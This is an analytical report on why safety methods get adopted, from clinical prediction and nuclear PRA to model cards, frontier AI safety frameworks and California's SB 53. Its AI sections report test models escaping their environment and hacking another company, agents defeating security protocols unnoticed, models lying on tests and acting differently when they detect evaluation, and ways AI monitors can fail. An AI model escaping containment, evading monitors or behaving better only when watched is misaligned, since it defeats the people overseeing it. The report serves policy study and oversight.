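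Companies now have legal reasons to publish as well, under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The largest American developers publish a great deal. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The cards are also hard to compare, because companies run different tests or run the same test under different conditions. Even xAI now publishes extensive documentation, which Campsie and colleagues say began with Grok 4.6.

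Chinese companies publish much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The study found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases, and in only nine by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately. The study also counts minor variants and flagship models equally, so its percentage is not comparable with the record of American flagships. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of model and system cards in general as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

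### A falling transparency score

Longer model cards and system cards do not necessarily give more information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 items, such as where their training data came from. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that it fell to 40.

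Both changes partly reflect how the index was compiled, as well as how open the companies were. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports about themselves, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 items as a result. For 2025 the researchers revised the items, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the revision made several of them harder to satisfy. The researchers also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14.

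Some companies nevertheless became more secretive. Under the same revised rules, Amazon lost two points, Google lost six and Meta lost 29. The French company Mistral lost 37, though this may be partly because the researchers had to gather its information themselves. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and emissions figures it had given a year earlier.

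The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that buys a model may have to explain it to its own regulator, so it has a reason to ask questions that a chatbot user would not. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. All five members of the industry's main safety body that they assessed scored in the middle. Most companies report tests of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

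### Whether a card changes anyone's decision

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the effect of model cards. They added their 42 new cards to popular models that had little or no documentation. They then compared how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for its comparison group. Downloads of the second batch of 16 models rose by 29%.

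The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, and both three-week periods included the holiday. With so few models, the safest conclusion is that a card may attract some users.

Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card is useful, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, the phone app's developer might read MoleCheck's card and choose a more suitable model. A study by Karen Boyd (2021) came closer to testing how documentation affects decisions. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet, a document much like a dataset card. Those with the datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. However, it was a small laboratory study,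 and engineers who notice a problem may still not delay a product because of it.

There is some evidence that publishing results by demographic group can change what developers do. In 2018, outside researchers showed that face-analysis software from three named companies made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and all three companies reduced those errors within about a year. But the researchers chose the test, applied it to every company and published the results by company, whereas a developer that writes its own model card decides what to test, what to compare and what to publish.

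Defenders of disclosure reply that a card can be useful even if hardly anyone reads it. Campsie and colleagues point to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of system cards are often as long as a book. Many people who would never open a system card can learn from one reader like him. A card also leaves a record, so if MoleCheck misses a cancer, a court can see what its developers knew. Developers who must fill in a table of results by group also have to run the tests first, which may lead them to fix a problem before release. This last benefit is plausible but hard to observe from outside, and it disappears if developers can fill the space with a general disclaimer.

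OpenAI's child-safety card reports that its model misses images of Black children. An organisation that uses the model can respond by lowering the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, and researchers know which failure to investigate. The makers of competing models publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether their models miss even more of these images. A buyer who compares the products today will find a serious published flaw only in OpenAI's.

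## Risk frameworks and dangerous-capability tests at AI developers

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance what a developer will do if test results are alarming, while a system card reports the results afterwards. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, when no law required it, and other large developers followed. Since January 2026, California has made the largest developers publish and follow a framework, but each company still decides what its framework requires.

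### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A Tier 1 model offers little that a search engine does not. A Tier 2 model gives people with only a basic technical background enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to make a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment.

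The line between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is a threshold. Nobody can test it directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon, so developers use substitutes called dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a developer writes 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong, and specialists answer 40% of them correctly. The developer decides in advance that any model scoring above 40% needs further testing, and its new model scores 55%. It then asks biologists to try for some weeks to get dangerous help from the model, and perhaps pays for a trial in which novices attempt safer laboratory work with and without the model.

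A low score on the questions would have been reassuring, but a high score does not prove that the model could help a novice, who also needs steady hands and the right equipment. OpenAI similarly says that its quick tests can help rule out a new tier but cannot establish that a model has reached one, and that the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

If the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, or cannot rule this out, it has to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold, so it released the model under stricter protections. It added filters to block conversations about making such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

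OpenAI's framework is vaguer about this last step. The company promises safeguards in proportion to the risk and says it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the framework's section on safety mitigations does not list what each tier requires, which leaves the company more discretion than the table of tiers suggests.

### Promises without a penalty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of risk frameworks for AI developers in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Early adopters gave up little by promising to slow down if a model became dangerous, because models were still weak.

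In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments turned the idea of risk frameworks into a public pledge. Twenty companies signed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research organisation CSIS. They promised to publish their frameworks, state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Breaking the pledge would embarrass a company but would not lead to a fine.

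Some companies soon found exceptions to their own safety commitments. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is a critic's account, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project that campaigns on the subject. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

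Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, while the standard model scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The company openly dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while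 competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's point applies to any framework in which the company that runs the test is also harmed by a bad result. The more a positive finding would harm the company, the more reason staff have to interpret an unclear result as negative. Weaker consequences reduce that temptation but also make the finding matter less.

Other revisions made some frameworks more permissive and others stricter. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for and extended its safety reviews to large deployments inside the company.

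### The fight over SB 1047

Developers objected much more strongly when a legislature proposed to write the rules. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement, which people called a kill switch, as one of the bill's most controversial provisions.

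OpenAI wrote that Congress, not a state, should deal with risks to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Companies that let anyone download their models feared liability for what other people did with them. Anthropic objected more narrowly to penalties before any harm had occurred, and after Wiener amended the bill it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

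Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that because the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, it would cover a large model doing harmless work but miss a small one in a dangerous role, and the public might feel safer than it was. This is a fair criticism of any size threshold, but there is a practical case for using one because new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by size.

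Wiener also wrote SB 53, which was much less demanding than his earlier bill and did not require a kill switch. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final version. New York's legislators did the same with their own bill after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the ones that resembled what companies already did.

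OpenAI still lobbied against SB 53, which Anthropic supported. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a letter in which OpenAI warned Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This was a weak objection to SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

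*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a better argument for light rules. It explains that AI changes so quickly that legislators risk locking in useless rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better laws later, though this depends on someone actually checking it.

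### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

METR has compared the three American state laws with the European Union's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with its AI Act. The state laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Public framework, report with each new model, most incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
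| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Similar |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit | January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Similar |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports. The code adds a framework and a report to the regulator before each release | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover |

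New York's law at first differed considerably from California's SB 53. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. Three months later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, proposed that Congress write the state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow than several state rules.

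The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026, takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The European maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

AI developers must comply with the act whether or not they sign the voluntary European code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies. The unit responsible for this work has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

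The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now seems to expect companies to have their documents ready. His firm represents AI developers, so he has seen this first-hand, but he also has an interest in persuading clients that they need help.

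SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own promises. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI also has two documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, and says its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

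Under this arrangement, no regulator can enforce the companies' detailed promises. Companies can argue that they might delete their ambitious commitments if they could be fined for breaking them, and that a voluntary document at least lets outsiders see what a company considers good practice.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made its first complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

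*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release, when doing so might still have changed what the company did.

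A second, simpler complaint came in September. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names four categories of risk: cyber offence, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, writes that OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models do not mention the tiers.

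OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

SB 53 lends the complaint some support. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers, they belong in that summary. If it did not, it is hard to see how it followed its framework, in which it says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk.

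But OpenAI had written only that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable," and it described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign. For cyber risk, the Astra card gave similar information under another name. The omission matters most for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

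Neither complaint seems to have led to a public ruling. In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that case concerns other incidents, which occurred during testing that year. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

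### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and gained access to another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules. The public learned of the first incident because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

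The incidents exposed a gap in the frameworks as well as in the law. Developers had designed the frameworks mainly to decide whether a model was safe to release, but the models in these incidents had not been released. OpenAI's document applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. OpenAI had already made such changes, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals and might also be necessary. A company that has paid for a safeguard gains if the law makes its competitors pay for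 it too.

Newsom acted the following month. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, cites AI agents that had defeated security protocols, some of them undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. It gave officials until 16 November to assess four ideas:

- placing independent inspectors inside the largest laboratories
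- having outsiders verify the frameworks and reports that companies file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control

Bonta filed his lawsuit two days before the governor published the results. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation by sending little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

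The governor's office announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards instead of the companies. Independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

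They are still a large change from what seemed possible a few months earlier. CSIS's analysis, which runs to June 2026, found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained one. The order cites the incidents as background, which is good evidence that they contributed. But they were not the only cause, because SB 813, one of the two bills on independent checking that Newsom signed in September, had been before the legislature since early 2025.

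The federal government had meanwhile kept to voluntary measures. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself. The White House considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order that followed in June made submission voluntary.

Some companies also acted without a law. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Although it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, it could still choose to slow down. But it also decides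 when to resume, and it has published no threshold that outsiders could use to check that decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

By 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Seoul pledge, made two and a half years earlier, was more specific because it at least committed each company to name its own limit.

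### Do the tests predict harm?

A developer who doubts the value of dangerous-capability tests could fairly ask whether a model that does well on them would help anyone do harm. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published one of the few direct tests of this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a novice completed a core set of tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

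Models of that generation had scored well on written biology tests, and Anthropic had already put one of them under its stricter protections. The trial supports the sceptic to some extent, because the models' good scores on paper did not translate into finished laboratory work. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could detect only a very large effect. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI help had more than tripled the success rate, to about 22%. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

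The trial tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, and the trial's result is no reassurance about those. A new trial takes months to run and report, and by then the models it tested are outdated too. Developers therefore have to rely on quicker tests whose link to real harm is uncertain.

The link looks stronger for cyberattacks. OpenAI's tests first put a model in the "high" category in February 2026, and by July other OpenAI models had gained access to another company's systems. The ratings were not exaggerated, but the containment and monitoring around the models failed, and capability tests do not measure those safeguards.

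A second doubt is whether models behave differently when they notice a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions when they altered its written reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more when they removed that awareness.

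Suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 1% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

If the model always believes that tasks in ordinary use are real, it misbehaves there three times as often as its system card reports. A better model might recognise 95% of tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour would then fall to about 1.3%, and the model would look safer even though it misbehaved just as often in ordinary use.

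Developers now report this problem themselves. OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. This is a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof of safety, but testing is still worthwhile because any failure it does find is informative.

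### Tools from older industries

Most frameworks start from a list of capabilities, but the incidents of 2026 also involved monitors, engineers and permissions. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard-analysis method, examines how such parts work together. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controller gets back. For every command in the diagram, they ask four questions about how it could become unsafe.

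In a simple case, an AI agent edits a company's software while a second AI model monitors it. The second model can pause the agent, and an engineer can lift the pause.

| Question about the command "pause" | Example |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives it? | The monitor lets the agent delete the backups |
| What if it comes when it should not? | The monitor pauses the agent halfway through an update and leaves the records inconsistent |
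| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The monitor pauses the agent after it has sent private data outside the company |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The engineer lifts the pause before anyone has read the log |

The analysts then look for causes. Perhaps the monitor receives only the agent's summary of its own work, or the engineer gets 500 alerts a day and approves them unread. A PRA that multiplied the failure rates of the parts could miss both causes, because every part would be working as its designers intended. The example is close to real practice, since METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

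Engineers use STPA in aviation and carmaking, and Google has used it on the systems behind its online services. At AI developers it is mostly a proposal. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied it to a published plan for controlling an untrustworthy AI agent and found possible causes of failure that a less systematic analysis might miss. He also noted that the leading companies did not describe any structured way of identifying hazards in detail. His study shows that STPA can produce a longer list of hazards, but it does not yet show that the list would prevent an accident.

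Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI in 2025, but PRA is harder to apply to AI than to machinery. Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but nobody has a comparable record of how often people try to make a pathogen with a chatbot, so analysts have to ask experts for many of the probabilities. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, but its framework gives no figures.

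Safety cases have made more progress. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described how a developer might argue that a model is safe. At first it can argue that the model is too weak to cause a disaster. Once that is no longer true, it has to argue that its safeguards would contain the model, or that the model would behave well without them. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has crossed one of its thresholds. Under the European code, developers have to explain in a report to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. They have to submit the report before release but, unlike the operator of an oil platform, don't have to wait for approval.

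Illinois will require audits from 2028, and no American state has yet passed a law requiring any of the other tools. The auditor will check whether a company followed its framework and published its reports, but not whether its models are safe. Gallagher objects that a company could pass by writing a framework that is easy to follow, and compares this with letting a business write the accounting rules that its auditors apply. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. California's November proposal for state standards would partly answer this objection. The state also has to find competent auditors. It has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and until December 2027 to begin a registry of AI auditors.

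Developers have borrowed only part of the idea of preregistration. OpenAI sets the scores that would signal a new tier before it runs its tests, but it does not publish those scores in its framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it changed them. xAI did publish its limit for lying, so critics could see within a week that it had made an exception. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial with novices and named completion of the core tasks as the main outcome. They therefore had to report first that they had found no difference, even though the results on four of the five separate tasks pointed towards one.

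## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score 57 years after Paul Meehl published evidence that formulas predict behaviour at least as well as experts, while English hospitals had to adopt the surgical checklist about a year after the study that made it famous. For each of the eight methods, the table lists what led people to adopt it, in chronological order.

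| Method | Main objection | What came first | What enforced use | Reported and observed use | Did outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical prediction | Every case is unique | Evidence, then mandate | Judges had to explain departures | Over half of Kentucky's early change had gone by 2016 | Better predictions, but no safer releases in Kentucky |
| PRA | Nobody can list every accident | Hope of a reassuring figure, then failure, then mandate | Regulators' orders, later savings for plant owners | Not measured | Unproven, since accidents are too rare |
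| Hazard studies and safety cases | They take too long | Incentive, then failure, then mandate | Inspectors. British oil platforms need an accepted safety case | Not measured | Unproven, since accidents are too rare |
| Study registration | It is a burden, and rivals can see the plan | Evidence, then failure, then mandate | Journals refuse unregistered trials | 62% of psychologists surveyed had preregistered a study, but only 7% of articles were preregistered | Probably fewer chance findings |
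| SATs | Too slow, no room for intuition | Failure, then mandate | Very little | Two in three analysts used them, but only 29% of sampled reports showed signs of it | No gain in accuracy in the most detailed test |
| Surgical checklist | Competent people don't need it | Evidence and mandate almost together | Orders to report use, and observers in Alberta | Alberta: nearly every operation reported, 41% done properly | Probably, where hospitals got training and feedback |
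| Model cards | No time, no credit | Incentive, then mandate | Nothing for years | 43% of models had cards in 2022, and 17% of cards covered limitations | Unknown |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Rules slow innovation | Voluntary promises, then mandate, then failure | Fines, mostly since 2026 | Not measured, though critics list broken promises | Unknown |

All eight methods were eventually mandated somewhere. Only registration and the surgical checklist have reasonable evidence that the results people cared about improved in practice, and other explanations remain even for those two.

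The practitioners differ in a way the table does not show. A surgeon or an intelligence analyst is one person deciding how to work, while a chemical company or an AI developer has lawyers, shareholders and competitors. Skipping a matrix saves an analyst an afternoon, whereas a company may keep a sale or avoid a lawsuit by leaving a weakness out of a model card. Satisfaction with one's own judgement therefore explains the analyst's resistance better than the company's.

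### How far evidence goes by itself

The table mostly supports the claim that evidence alone rarely gets satisfied practitioners to change their methods. Clinicians carried on as before after Meehl's book, and medical researchers did the same for 18 years after John Simes showed that published cancer trials gave a biased picture. The intelligence agencies had strong evidence for forecasting tournaments but still did not make forecasts from them a regular part of their reports.

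Researchers have also tested the claim directly by sending doctors printed guidelines and articles. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, covers 84 studies in *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*. Practice typically improved by four percentage points, and there was probably little or no difference to patients' health. If half the doctors in a hospital already followed a guideline, posting it to everyone would raise that to about 54%.

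Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* pooled trials in which researchers measured what health professionals did and showed them the results. Desired practice rose by an average of 6.2 points, but the median improvement was 2.7, no better than that of a leaflet. Feedback worked better when it described the individual's own practice, compared it with that of top performers, and came through a respected colleague. It also worked better where practice had been poor to begin with.

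Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects in the trials. In Alberta, by contrast, monthly audits accompanied a large rise in proper use of the surgical checklist. Perhaps the people running the trials repeated feedback mainly when the problem was hard to fix.

The English intensive-care unit that rebuilt its practice after seeing its own infection rate is a better counterexample to the claim than the surgical checklist, although other units saw bad figures and dismissed them. Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly and without a scandal, but the study persuaded officials, who then ordered surgeons to use it. Four countries had also started national programmes before the study appeared, so the study can't explain all of the adoption.

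The sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, offered an explanation for this pattern. People take up a new practice more readily if they can see that it beats the old one, if it fits their values, and if they can understand it easily and try it on a small scale. In 2004, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed research on health services and found good support for most of this. If Rogers's explanation is right, methods that prevent accidents should spread slowly, because people can't see an accident that didn't happen. His explanation also fits the finding that psychologists took up data sharing, which they can do in an afternoon, faster than preregistration.

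Rogers's account explains the adoption of PRA less well. PRA is complicated, hard to try out and slow to show results, yet every American nuclear plant has one because the regulator required every plant to look for its own weaknesses. Rogers and Greenhalgh also found that people adopt a method more easily if they can adapt it, but adapting a method can remove the part that matters. Most of the British analysts trained in ACH, for example, dropped its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Greenhalgh and colleagues rightly warned that a method's advantages depend on who is using it and where, but this makes it easier to use the theory to explain why a method failed than to predict that it would.

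### After a disaster, the method on the shelf

In four cases (PRA, hazard studies, trial registration and SATs), a failure came before the mandate, and the method already existed before the failure. The *Reactor Safety Study* was more than three years old when Three Mile Island melted down, and a public trial registry had been open for four years when New York sued GlaxoSmithKline.

Birkland argues in *Lessons of Disaster* that a disaster leads to new policy only under certain conditions, which include media attention, organised advocates and ideas that people can already draw on. Legislators in a hurry choose from the methods already available, so they may adopt a poor one.

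In a summary for The Society Pages, Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns and counts only one as real learning. In the other four, governments act without investigating, investigate superficially, make changes unrelated to the findings, or investigate well and then do nothing. The United States, for example, created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission on the September 11 attacks. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland argues that many official reports exist mainly to prove that somebody in authority has "done something".

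The inquiry into the Iraq intelligence fits none of the five patterns well. The Senate committee investigated seriously and found that analysts had not questioned a shared assumption, and the law that followed addressed that fault. But when researchers later tested the best-known technique, it did not make analysts more accurate. An inquiry can find what went wrong without being able to tell whether the proposed remedy works.

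After a failure, people seem to adopt whatever method is at hand, but three cases suggest that it is sometimes the right one. Trial registration directly addressed what GlaxoSmithKline was accused of. The accident at Three Mile Island revived a method whose users had warned about small leaks and operators' mistakes. Lord Cullen's reasons for proposing safety cases after Piper Alpha still look sound.

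A failure also doesn't always lead to a mandate. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out that not every disaster focuses political attention. The EPA weakened its chemical safety rules in 2019 within weeks of an explosion at a Texas plant. Mandates also came without a disaster, as with the surgical checklist and California's first AI safety law. The California law took effect six months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment.

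### Paper adoption, ordered and voluntary

Mandates are expected to produce adoption on paper quickly, and in several cases they did. The number of registered trials rose by 73% in under five months, and Ontario's hospitals soon reported almost perfect use of the checklist. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why an organisation's formal procedures can differ from how its staff work. Organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures partly because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. General procedures often suit particular cases badly, so managers keep the procedure for show and let staff work much as before. Managers also avoid close inspection, which "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

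Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the widest gaps between formal procedures and actual work where outsiders find it hardest to judge the product. A school's teaching, for example, is much harder for outsiders to judge than a car. Intelligence agencies, whose own quality reviews did not try to measure accuracy, fit this pattern, as do the English intensive-care units that did not know their infection rates. Meyer and Rowan expected committed staff to keep the work going informally, and did not think such organisations were frauds. In the English units, hand-washing was mostly very good even where the checklist had become an audit form.

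The theory gives less reason to expect hospitals to look for their own failures every month, as they did in Alberta. A record of poor practice was useful to a head of surgery who wanted to change how people worked.

Some mandates did not produce even the required paperwork. Almost 19 years after Congress ordered companies and researchers to post trial results, nearly 30% of the trials covered had none posted. Kentucky is evidence against the claim that mandates produce only paperwork, because its judges changed their decisions at first, though they later drifted back. This pattern fits Rogers's suggestion that compulsion may help a practice start but make it less likely to last. However, the evidence for that suggestion was indirect, and one state's courts are not enough to confirm it.

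Volunteers behave in much the same way, which is a bigger problem for the claim. About half of psychologists' preregistrations lack at least one basic element, and most developers who chose to write a model card left out the model's limitations. People who face no penalty can still get credit for a document without doing the difficult parts. Mandates get documents produced faster, but they are not the only reason people adopt a method only on paper.

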